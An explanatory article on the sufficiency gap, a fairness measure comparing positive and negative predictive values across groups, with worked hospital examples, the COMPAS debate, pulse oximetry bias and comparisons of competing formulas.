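# The Sufficiency Gap: Measuring Whether a Predicted Label Means the Same Thing for Every Group

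## What do predictive values, error rates and group fairness mean?

The sufficiency gap measures how differently a yes-or-no prediction should be read for two groups. It is the average of two differences between the groups, one in how often a "yes" is right and one in how often a "no" is right, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is used in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions serve some groups worse than others. For example, a hospital might use a model to label patients high or low risk and offer extra care to those at high risk. If "low risk" patients in one group are severely ill more often than "low risk" patients in another, a doctor who reads the label the same way for everyone will underestimate illness in the first group.

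All the quantities behind this measure come from counting people in a table with four cells.

### One group of patients

Group A consists of 1,000 invented patients. A model gives each one a predicted label, high risk or low risk. Doctors later establish which patients were severely ill. This finding is the outcome used to check the label.

| Group A | Severely ill | Not severely ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
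| Labelled high risk | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. The 120 ill patients with a high-risk label are true positives, and the 80 patients who have the label without the illness are false positives. The 40 ill patients with a low-risk label are false negatives, and the other 760 are true negatives. "Positive" refers to whatever the model is meant to detect, in this case severe illness, whether or not it is desirable. People usually want the positive label in hiring but dread it in loan default prediction. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that this reversal often causes confusion.

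The bottom row gives the base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome, whatever the model predicted. Here it is 160 of 1,000, or 0.16. The other quantities each use a single row or column.

| Quantity | Among these patients | Share who | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 200 labelled high risk | are severely ill (120) | 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 800 labelled low risk | are not severely ill (760) | 0.95 |
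| False omission rate (FOR) | 800 labelled low risk | are severely ill (40) | 0.05 |
| True positive rate | 160 severely ill | have the high-risk label (120) | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 840 not severely ill | have the high-risk label (80) | 0.095 |

The false omission rate is 1 minus the NPV. Likewise, a true positive rate of 0.75 implies a false negative rate of 0.25.

A predictive value is calculated among patients with the same label, whereas an error rate is calculated among patients with the same true condition. In group A, the model labels 800 patients low risk, and 40 of them are severely ill. A clinician who sees a low-risk label can therefore put the patient's chance of severe illness at 5%. Those same 40 patients are a quarter of the 160 severely ill people in the group, so a severely ill patient has a 25% chance of being missed. A hospital could truthfully report that its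 low-risk label is right 95% of the time even though the model misses a quarter of severely ill patients.

### Three kinds of equality between groups

A second group has its own table, which raises the question of which of these quantities should be equal across the two groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of answers, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort into three families. In the formulas below, Y is the outcome (1 for severely ill, 0 for not), Ŷ is the predicted label (1 for high risk, 0 for low risk), and G is the group. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people described after it.

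Independence, also called demographic parity, holds when the model gives the high-risk label to the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Separation, also called equalized odds, holds when people with the same outcome have the same chance of the high-risk label in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Sufficiency holds when people with the same label have the same chance of the outcome in every group, so that group membership adds nothing once the label is known:

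P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = b), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Independence requires that 20% of group B be labeled high-risk, as in group A. Separation requires group B to match group A's true positive rate of 0.75 and false positive rate of 0.095. Sufficiency requires it to match group A's PPV of 0.60 and NPV of 0.95, a condition called predictive-value parity.

Predictive-value parity is easy to confuse with predictive parity, which usually means equal PPV alone. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, note that some authors also use "predictive parity" for the stricter condition. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, treat equal PPV and equal false omission rates as separate criteria and define sufficiency as the combination. If group B had a PPV of 0.60 and a false omission rate of 0.15, predictive parity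 would hold exactly, but people labelled low-risk would be three times as likely to have severe illness in group B as in group A.

A single identity connects the three families. The share of group A that is both ill and labelled high risk is 120 in 1,000, or 0.12, and there are two ways to reach it:

PPV × share labelled high risk = true positive rate × base rate

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12

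Garg and colleagues use the general form of this identity to compare the criteria. Sufficiency constrains the PPV, independence constrains the share labelled high risk, and separation constrains the true positive rate. The choice of model cannot change a group's base rate. When base rates differ between groups, at least one other quantity in the equation must differ too, which is why the criteria conflict.

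Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) argue in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* that separation reflects the point of view of the people whom the model judges, and sufficiency that of the decision maker, who sees labels and learns the truth only afterwards, if at all. A bank, for example, finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it refused would have done so. It can therefore calculate how often its approvals were right, but it can't directly calculate how often its refusals were. Calculating an NPV requires following up the people whom the model passed over.

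Castelnovo and colleagues also warn that separation and sufficiency both assume the recorded outcome is correct. If doctors underdiagnose severe illness in group B, the measured false omission rate for that group will be lower than the true rate. Independence avoids this problem because it ignores outcomes, but that is also its main weakness. A hospital could satisfy it by picking patients carefully in one group and at random in the other.

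*Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the widely available programming library Fairlearn, covers demographic parity, equalized odds and a relaxed form of equalized odds that compares only true positive rates. None of these compares predictive values, so an analyst who relied on the guide alone could finish an audit without learning whether "low risk" means the same thing for each group.

### Risk scores and thresholds

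Most models produce a risk score rather than a label. The score is a number that expresses how likely the outcome is, and somebody then chooses a threshold. Patients who score at or above it are labelled high-risk, and the rest are labelled low-risk. The hospital treating group A might have set its threshold at 0.35. Lowering it to 0.25 would identify at least as many of the 160 ill patients, but would probably also label more of the 840 others high-risk. Each threshold produces its own confusion table. PPV, NPV and the error rates therefore depend on both the score and the threshold, and changing the threshold can change all of them even if the model stays the same.

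The score itself can also satisfy sufficiency, which requires the outcome to be equally common in each group at every value of the score. Calibration within groups is stricter because it also requires the outcome's rate to equal the score. Among people with a score of 0.30, for example, sufficiency requires the same proportion to be severely ill in groups A and B, and calibration requires that proportion to be 30%.

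Suppose that in each group, 20% of the patients with a score of 0.30 turn out to be ill. Calibration fails because the score is too high, but sufficiency still holds because it is too high by the same amount in both groups. Replacing every 0.30 with 0.20 fixes the calibration. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by renaming its values in the same way for all groups. They therefore regard the two properties as essentially equivalent. Terminology is again unsettled, since Garg and colleagues use "calibration" for the weaker condition, sufficiency.

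Neither property makes a score useful. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give the example of a score that assigns each person the average for their group. Every patient in group A would receive 0.16, and every patient in a group with a base rate of 0.25 would receive 0.25. Such a score is perfectly calibrated within groups, but a doctor could not use it to decide which patient in group A to see first. A label also does not automatically keep the properties of the score it is made from. According to *Classification*, calibration is typically lost when a score with many values is converted to a binary one, because each label groups together people with quite different scores.

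### From college admissions to the courts

These ideas are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led people to ask whether admission and employment tests discriminated against black applicants, and psychologists who worked on testing tried to answer with statistics. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, compared the Scholastic Aptitude Test scores of black and white students at three integrated colleges with their later grades. She called a test biased against a subgroup if its predictions for members of that subgroup were consistently too high or too low. Her standard is close to sufficiency, which requires that group membership not help to predict the grade once the score is known. She found little evidence of bias by this standard, but Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, note that later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher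 grades for black students than they earned.

Critics such as Robert Thorndike objected in the early 1970s that Cleary's definition took no account of the unequal error rates that arise when groups have different base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, Robert Linn described equal PPV the same year, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal PPV together with equal NPV in 1976. Linn, Petersen and Novick were exploring possible criteria and did not recommend the ones they described. This research had largely stopped by the end of the decade, with no agreement on which definition to use.

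The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists set out how they had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with arrest records for the following two years. They treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts give these figures:

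| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| NPV | 0.65 | 0.71 |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups and that error rates naturally differ when an unbiased rule is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica responded by quoting the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the judge's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

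Northpointe's claim of equality was only approximately true. The PPVs differ by about four percentage points and the NPVs by about six. With either label, black defendants were arrested again more often than white defendants. The predictive values alone might suggest that the label was slightly lenient towards black defendants, while the error rates suggest that it was harsh. The data cannot show which reading is fairer, partly because an arrest is an imperfect record of a crime. Heavier policing of one group would raise its arrest rate even if its behaviour were no different.

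The two kinds of rate are easy to mix up, even for people who calculate them. The 45% and 23% are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who were rated higher risk (805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants), but ProPublica's answer to Northpointe described them as shares of the defendants rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so a reader who took ProPublica's description literally would wrongly conclude that this share was higher for black defendants.

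A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a processing error that left too large a share of reoffenders in the two-year dataset, raising the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the PPV and NPV but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. To see why, suppose a clerk lost the records of a random half of the patients in group A who were not severely ill. The high-risk row would then hold 120 ill patients and 40 others, and the PPV would rise from 0.60 to 0.75. The NPV would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90. The true positive rate would remain 0.75 and the false positive rate 0.095, because each uses only one column of the table. If the clerk lost those records in only one of two groups, their predictive values would differ even if the model had worked equally well for both.

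## How is the sufficiency gap defined and calculated?

The version of the sufficiency gap that averages a PPV difference and an NPV difference comes from Shui, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning through Implicit Path Alignment*, a machine-learning paper about training models to satisfy sufficiency. For two groups, a and b, they define it as:

Sufficiency gap = ½ × Σ |P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = a) − P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = b)|, summed over y = 0 and y = 1

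Their paper codes the two labels as −1 and 1. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) restates the formula with 0 and 1, as above.

The same y stands on both sides of each bar, so each probability is the share of people with a given label for whom that label is right. This share is the PPV when y is 1 and the NPV when y is 0, so the formula simplifies to:

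Sufficiency gap = ½ × (|PPV of a − PPV of b| + |NPV of a − NPV of b|)

### A second group of patients

Group B also has 1,000 invented patients. The model labels 200 of them high risk, the same number as in group A, but more of group B's patients are severely ill.

| Group B | Severely ill | Not severely ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Labelled low risk | 120 | 680 | 800 |
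| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The calculation takes one predictive value from each row of each group's table:

| | Group A | Group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 120 / 200 = 0.60 | 140 / 200 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| NPV | 760 / 800 = 0.95 | 680 / 800 = 0.85 | 0.10 |

Sufficiency gap = ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10

Using false omission rates instead of NPVs gives the same answer, because 0.05 and 0.15 are as far apart as 0.95 and 0.85. A high-risk label means a 60% chance of severe illness in group A and 70% in group B. A low-risk label means a 5% chance in group A and 15% in group B. The gap of 0.10 is the average of these two differences between the groups.

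A gap of 0 means predictive-value parity holds. A model that never makes a mistake has a gap of 0, but so does a poor model that is equally unreliable for both groups. The gap reaches 1 if every label is right in one group and wrong in the other. It also reaches 1 if everyone in one group is ill and nobody in the other is, provided the model gives both labels in both groups.

Real values are much lower. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give a gap of about 0.05 between Black and white defendants. For a model that detects toxic online comments, Shui and colleagues report a gap of 0.173 between comments labelled with a Black identity and those labelled with an Asian identity. They report 0.210 between men and women for a model that predicts whether annotators rated a celebrity's photograph as attractive. Neither model was trained to reduce the gap.

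### What the formula ignores

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each difference. Suppose group B's PPV were 0.50 instead of 0.70, with its NPV still at 0.85. The PPVs would still differ by 0.10, so the gap would still be 0.10. In the original table, group B's patients are ill more often than group A's after either label. In the altered one, they are ill more often after a low-risk label but less often after a high-risk label, so both labels are less reliable for group B. A doctor would need to correct for these two patterns differently, but could not tell from the gap alone which one is present.

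AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, includes a similar average that keeps the signs:

½ × [(PPV of b − PPV of a) + (FOR of b − FOR of a)]

For the original groups this gives +0.10, and the plus sign shows that group B has the higher rate of illness for a given label. But for the altered group B, the two differences are −0.10 and +0.10, which cancel to 0. A signed average can therefore be 0 even when there is a large disparity, and an unsigned average doesn't show the disparity's direction. The toolkit's documentation lists both signed and absolute averages for error rates, but only the signed average for predictive values. An analyst can avoid both problems by reporting the PPV and NPV differences separately, with their signs.

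The formula also uses differences, not ratios. The PPVs of 0.60 and 0.70 add as much to the gap as the false omission rates of 0.05 and 0.15, although the higher PPV is only a sixth above the lower one and the higher false omission rate is three times the lower one. This matters most when the outcome is rare. If 1% of low-risk patients in one group and 3% in the other had an undetected cancer, the difference would add only 0.01 to the gap.

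The two labels have equal weight in the gap, however many people receive each one. In groups A and B, 80% of patients have the low-risk label, but it counts no more than the high-risk label. If the hospital could offer extra care to only 2% of patients, the predictive value for those 2% would still count as much as the predictive value for the other 98%. One can defend equal weights because a rare label may have the most serious consequences, but the formula doesn't account for consequences or for the sizes of the groups.

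The gap is undefined if the model gives nobody in one group a particular label. If it labelled no one in group B high risk, for example, that group's PPV would be 0 divided by 0. This can easily happen when a group is small or the threshold is high. Entering 0 for the missing difference would record perfect agreement without any evidence for it. If only two or three people in a group receive the label, the gap can be calculated but is very uncertain.

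### Another measure with the same name

Liu and colleagues had already used the term "sufficiency gap" for a different quantity. They compare each group with the whole population instead of comparing two groups with each other. For each person, they take the outcome rate among everyone with the same score, and the outcome rate among members of that person's own group with the same score. They then average the absolute difference over all people:

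E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, G)| ]

Here S is the score and E is the average over the population. A label is a score with only two possible values, so the formula also works for the labels in groups A and B. Of the 400 patients labelled high risk in the two groups together, 260 are severely ill, a rate of 0.65. Group A's rate of 0.60 and group B's rate of 0.70 each differ from that by 0.05. Of the 1,600 labelled low risk, 160 are severely ill, a rate of 0.10, and the groups' rates of 0.05 and 0.15 also differ from it by 0.05. The difference is 0.05 for every patient, so the average is 0.05, half the figure from the other formula.

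The two formulas can differ by more than a factor of two when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose group B had only 100 patients, with the same PPV and NPV as before. The sufficiency gap would still be 0.10, but Liu and colleagues' measure would fall to about 0.017, because the population rates would be close to those of the larger group A. They also define a version for a single group, which would be about 0.009 for group A and 0.091 for group B. This breakdown can reveal a large disparity for a small group that barely affects the overall figure.

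Liu and colleagues' measure also weights labels by how common they are. With the original group sizes, a difference of 0.10 in PPV alone would produce a value of 0.01, since only a fifth of patients have the high-risk label. The same difference in NPV alone would produce 0.04. The sufficiency gap would be 0.05 in both cases. The sufficiency gap can be as large as 1, while the maximum for Liu and colleagues' measure is 0.5.

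Their approach works for any number of groups and score values, and an empty cell in the table causes no trouble because it contains nobody to count. *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (Shui, Xu et al., 2022) uses it for data with many small groups and calls it the "group sufficiency gap". Changjian Shui is the first author of both 2022 papers, so a citation to "Shui et al. (2022)" does not show which formula somebody used.

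### Versions that use PPV alone

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) measures sufficiency by the absolute difference in PPV and leaves out NPV. The positive outcome there is repayment, so PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, and applicants whom the bank wrongly refused don't affect the measure. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) also uses only the PPV difference.

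This version also happens to give 0.10 for groups A and B. If group B's PPV were 0.60, this version would give 0, however far apart the NPVs were. The result also depends on which outcome the analyst treats as positive. If "not severely ill" were the positive outcome, the same formula would compare what are now the NPVs. This choice doesn't affect the sufficiency gap, because swapping the outcomes only swaps its two halves.

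Leaving out NPV can matter in practice. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests PPV and NPV separately for black and white people, using one-sided tests that preserve the direction of each difference. It reports statistically significant NPV differences for every model except logistic regression. A measure based on PPV alone would miss all of these differences.

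### Predictions that are numbers

Some models predict a quantity, such as a student's grade average or a person's income. Hardly anyone then has exactly the same prediction as anyone else, so one cannot compare outcomes among people with identical predictions. Shui, Chen and colleagues therefore give a separate definition for regression, the prediction of numerical values:

∫ |P(Y ≤ t | Ŷ ≤ t, G = a) − P(Y ≤ t | Ŷ ≤ t, G = b)| dt

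Here Y and Ŷ are the actual and predicted values, and t is a cut-off. For example, a model might predict how many days patients will spend in hospital, with t set at 5. If 90% of the group A patients predicted to stay 5 days or fewer actually do so, compared with 75% in group B, the difference at this cut-off is 0.15. The integral adds up the differences over all cut-offs. In practice, the researchers averaged the differences at 33 chosen values of t.

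At each cut-off t, this means labelling predictions up to t as "low" and comparing the groups' NPVs. The formula has no counterpart to PPV, so the regression version is not simply the binary version with more labels. The researchers give its range as 0 to 1, but the integral is only sure to stay in that range if the outcome's scale is no more than one unit long. On a grade scale from 0 to 4, the integral could in principle exceed 1, though the average over sampled cut-offs cannot. For models with ordinary training, they report sufficiency gaps of 0.160 for law students' grades (white versus non-white) and 0.246 for incomes (men versus women).

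Risk scores need another approach because the prediction is a number while the outcome is still yes or no. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024) compares the groups' outcome rates at each score and averages the absolute differences. The average can weight scores equally across the scale or by how many people have each score.

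The choice of weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 90% of patients score below 0.5, where the groups' illness rates differ by 0.02, and the other 10% score above 0.5, where the rates differ by 0.12. Equal weighting gives 0.07, and weighting by frequency gives 0.03. Becker and colleagues point out that someone could lower the equally weighted figure by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups agree and squeezing the parts where they don't. Weighting by frequency prevents this kind of rescaling from lowering the figure while leaving the ranking of patients, and so the model's usefulness, unchanged.

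"The Sufficiency Gap" also splits the total by which group has the higher rate at each score, which recovers the direction of the differences that absolute values remove. If group B were more often ill at scores below 0.5 and group A at scores above it, the 0.03 would consist of 0.018 in one direction and 0.012 in the other.

### More than two groups or two labels

The sufficiency gap compares two groups. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists four ways to extend a difference in PPV to more groups, and the same options exist for NPV. Adding a group C, in which 100 of the 200 patients labelled high risk are severely ill, shows how the methods differ. The PPVs are 0.60 in group A, 0.70 in group B and 0.50 in group C. The first two methods need a reference group, which here is group A.

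| Method | Differences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all other groups and compare them with the reference group | 0 | 0 |
| Compare each other group with the reference group, then average | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Compare each group with everyone outside it, then average | 0, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Compare every pair of groups, then average | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Take the largest difference between any two groups | 0.20 | 0.20 |

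Combining groups B and C hides the disparity completely, because one has a higher PPV than group A and the other a lower one.

The last row comes from Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues' *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), not from Bian and You. They also allow for more than two labels, or classes. For each class, they calculate how often that label is right in each group. Their measure, multi-class predictive parity, is the largest difference between any two groups for any class. They justify using the largest difference with John Rawls's principle that one should judge a system by how it treats the worst-off group. Averaging could hide a severe disparity among mild ones, and taking the maximum avoids this. But the maximum can only stay the same or rise as an analyst adds groups and classes, so an audit of twenty groups will tend to look worse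 than an audit of two.

With two labels, their measure is between one and two times the sufficiency gap, so it is 0 exactly when the gap is 0.

With three or more labels, even a value of 0 does not guarantee sufficiency. Suppose a hospital labels patients as low, medium or high risk, and the medium label is right for 70% of the patients who receive it in both groups. In group A, another 25% are actually low risk and 5% are high risk, while in group B those two figures are reversed. The medium label therefore understates risk five times as often in group B. Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only how often labels are right. This limitation doesn't arise with two labels, because each label can be wrong in only one way.

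Analysts often avoid multi-class measures by reducing the problem to yes-or-no questions, such as "high risk or not?". Grazioso and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether students will drop out, remain enrolled or graduate, with groups defined by gender and international status. Their multi-class measure gave 0.63. The yes-or-no versions ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, depending on the class and on whether the researchers merged the other classes before or after training.

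They call these lower figures underestimates, but part of the difference follows from the arithmetic. When they merged classes after training, each yes-or-no figure was one class's PPV difference averaged over ten test samples. Their measure takes the largest class difference in each sample before averaging, so it can never be lower than any of the three yes-or-no figures.

### Comparing published figures

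These measures can even rank two models in opposite orders. In the table below, group A always has a PPV of 0.60 and an NPV of 0.95. Group B's NPV is always 0.85, but its PPV varies by column. Each group has 200 patients labelled high risk and 800 labelled low risk.

| Measure | Group B's PPV is 0.70 | Group B's PPV is 0.60 | Group B's PPV is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
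| Signed average in AIF360 (B minus A) | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| PPV difference alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues' sufficiency gap | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Largest difference (Grazioso and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in PPV + NPV | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last row comes from an earlier multi-class formula by Purificato and colleagues, which Grazioso and colleagues criticise. For each group, it adds up how often each label is right, then compares the totals. In the first column, both groups have a total of 1.55, so the formula gives a disparity of zero.

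A reader therefore cannot conclude that a model with a published figure of 0.05 is fairer than one with 0.10 without checking that both figures come from the same formula. The names of measures and software are not reliable guides to the formula used. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that sufficiency is also called "conditional use accuracy equality" and "overall predictive parity". *Fairmetrics* (2025) describes a package for the statistical language R that compares PPVs and NPVs separately, while Grazioso and colleagues' Python library, also named FairMetrics, reports the largest difference. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the four counts for each group, from which anyone can calculate all six measures in the table.

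## What can a high-risk or low-risk label show about underestimated illness?

Shui and colleagues explain the sufficiency gap with a health system that gives every patient one of two labels, high risk or low risk. Some patients with the low-risk label are in fact high risk, and in the example this is true of a larger share of Black patients than of white patients:

P(in fact high risk | labelled low risk, Black) > P(in fact high risk | labelled low risk, white)

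They conclude that the system underestimates how ill Black patients are. Zhao and colleagues repeat the example but say, more carefully, that the system underestimates illness *more* for Black patients than for white patients. Both papers credit the finding to a 2019 hospital study. That study compared patients with equal risk scores, which the papers simplify to two labels.

### From a false omission rate to underestimated illness

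The inequality compares two false omission rates, which are 5% in group A and 15% in group B. A "low risk" label doesn't include a probability, so a doctor who reads it has to estimate one. Suppose the doctor has treated both groups equally often and has learned that 10% of low-risk patients are severely ill (160 of 1,600). Using that figure for every low-risk patient overestimates illness in group A by five percentage points and underestimates it in group B by five. The doctor would expect 80 severely ill patients among the 800 labeled low-risk in each group, but there are 40 in group A and 120 in group B. A doctor whose experience came mostly from group A would underestimate illness in group B by nearly ten points.

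The word "more" in Zhao and colleagues' claim matters because the low-risk label understates the condition of every severely ill patient who receives it, in either group. Group B has 80 more of these patients than the other group.

Cleary's definition of test bias covered predictions that were consistently too high or too low, but Hutchinson and Mitchell quote her as adding that bias may suggest unfairness particularly when the prediction is too low. A student with a low predicted grade could lose a college place, and a patient with a low predicted risk can miss out on extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe programmes that provide this care through teams of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer attention from trained staff. A severely ill patient with a low-risk label may get none of this, and a doctor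 reassured by the label may look less closely.

The same problem occurs in practice with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and tend to read too high in people with darker skin. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients whose readings were between 92% and 96%. Their actual blood oxygen was dangerously low, below 88%, in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. If a reading of 92% to 96% is treated as a low-risk label, these percentages are its false omission rates. The teaching case warns that a hospital may send home a patient with dangerously low oxygen because of such a reading.

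The relative disparity also grows as readings become higher and more reassuring. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* uses published average errors to estimate that 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients with a reading of 94% have dangerously low oxygen. The estimated rate for Black patients is about 1.5 times the rate for white patients at a reading of 92%, and about 6.6 times at 100%. These figures are estimates from a model that assumes normally distributed errors, not counts of patients.

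Hidden low oxygen can delay treatment. The review *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* cites research on adults in hospital with COVID-19 that linked it to less timely oxygen therapy. Even among patients whom staff recognised as eligible for treatment, the median delay was an hour longer for Black patients.

### Why a higher PPV can be a sign of disadvantage

Group B's PPV is 0.70 and group A's is 0.60, so the model's positive predictions are correct more often for group B. Grazioso and colleagues say that decision makers who need reliability care most about correct positive predictions, such as whether a patient labelled sick is sick. But group B's PPV could be higher because its patients had to be sicker to get the label, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model works better for them.

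Suppose the hospital wants to flag everyone whose risk of severe illness is at least 35%, but the score understates risk in group B. The 800 group B patients labeled low-risk include 100 who each have a true risk of 45% but a score of 0.30. Forty-five of those 100 are severely ill.

| Group B | Labelled high risk | PPV | Labelled low risk | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the score were right | 300, of whom 185 are ill | 0.62 | 700, of whom 75 are ill | 0.11 |
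| With the understated score | 200, of whom 140 are ill | 0.70 | 800, of whom 120 are ill | 0.15 |

Understating the risk raises both the PPV and the false omission rate. The 100 patients labeled low-risk as a result are ill less often than the 200 the model still flags, so leaving them out of the flagged group raises the PPV. They are ill more often than the other 700 low-risk patients, so adding them to the low-risk group raises the false omission rate.

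Economists have used this reasoning to look for discrimination since the 1950s. The "outcome test", introduced by Gary Becker, compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) notes that the outcome test amounts to checking for equal PPVs. A bank can apply a double standard without intending to. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, point out that applying one threshold to estimates that are too low for one group has the same effect as applying a stricter threshold to that group.

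There is clinical evidence that understated risk keeps people out of the high-risk group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares a risk score that ignored race with one that took it into account. The race-blind score underestimated risk for Black participants. They made up 66.1% of the people it ranked in the top half for risk, compared with 74.4% under the adjusted score.

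Whether a stricter bar disadvantages a group depends on what the label leads to. In the hospital, it leads to extra care. In a police search, it leads to an intrusion, so the disadvantaged group is the one with the *low* success rate, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to search its members. COMPAS is similar to the police case, because a defendant labelled high-risk can lose their freedom. Its predictive values, taken alone, suggested that the label was slightly lenient towards Black defendants, which would have helped them. The sign of a difference between groups indicates the direction of an error, but whom the error harms depends on how people use the label.

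### Reading the two differences together

The example from Shui and colleagues mentions only the false omission rates, which alone can't distinguish a group whose illness the label underestimates throughout from one for which the label is simply less accurate. For example, group C had a PPV of 0.50 in the previous section. Suppose that 120 of its 800 low-risk patients are severely ill, as in group B.

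| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill among 200 labelled high risk | 120 | 140 | 100 |
| Severely ill among 800 labelled low risk | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False omission rate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| PPV minus group A's | – | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| False omission rate minus group A's | – | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Sufficiency gap with group A | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

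The inequality in the example holds for both B and C when compared with A, but among patients labeled high-risk, only group B's are sicker than group A's.

The two groups therefore need different remedies. If the score understates group B's risk, correcting it will move some of the missed patients into the care programme. Raising every score in group C would also catch some missed patients, but half of those already flagged are not severely ill, and higher scores would probably flag many more patients like them. Group C needs a model that better distinguishes its ill patients from its healthy ones. Its problem, "unequal accuracy", is no less serious than an understated score, because its 120 missed patients are no better off than group B's.

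Nor does the gap identify which group is worse off, since it would still be 0.10 if groups A and B exchanged tables.

The signed differences separate these possibilities:

| PPV, compared with the other group | False omission rate, compared with the other group | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The label underestimates this group's illness |
| Lower | Lower | The label overestimates this group's illness |
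| Lower | Higher | The label is less accurate for this group |
| Higher | Lower | The label is more accurate for this group |

"Underestimates" and "overestimates" are relative to the other group. The label could underestimate illness in both groups, and the comparison would show only which group's illness it underestimates more.

### When the score is not at fault

A group with a higher base rate can be sicker under both labels even if the score is exactly right. Suppose group A has 800 patients with a true risk of 0.05 and 200 with a true risk of 0.60, while group B has 800 at 0.15 and 200 at 0.70. A score that reported these risks perfectly, with a threshold of 0.35 for everyone, would be expected to produce the tables for groups A and B. A doctor who saw only the label would still underestimate group B's illness, because "low risk" covers both 0.05 and 0.15, even though the score would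 have no error for the hospital to correct.

Both causes can act together. In the earlier example, correcting group B's scores reduced its PPV to 0.62 and its false omission rate to 0.11, both still above group A's 0.60 and 0.05, so the understated scores explained only part of the difference.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this problem also arises in practice. In data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, differences in the groups' risk distributions could make the outcome test misleading. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* goes further, arguing that because sufficiency does not measure differences in thresholds, it is unclear why it should matter morally. That goes too far for the hospital example, where a doctor can misread the label whatever causes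 the difference in PPV. But it is a good reason not to treat that difference as proof of a double standard.

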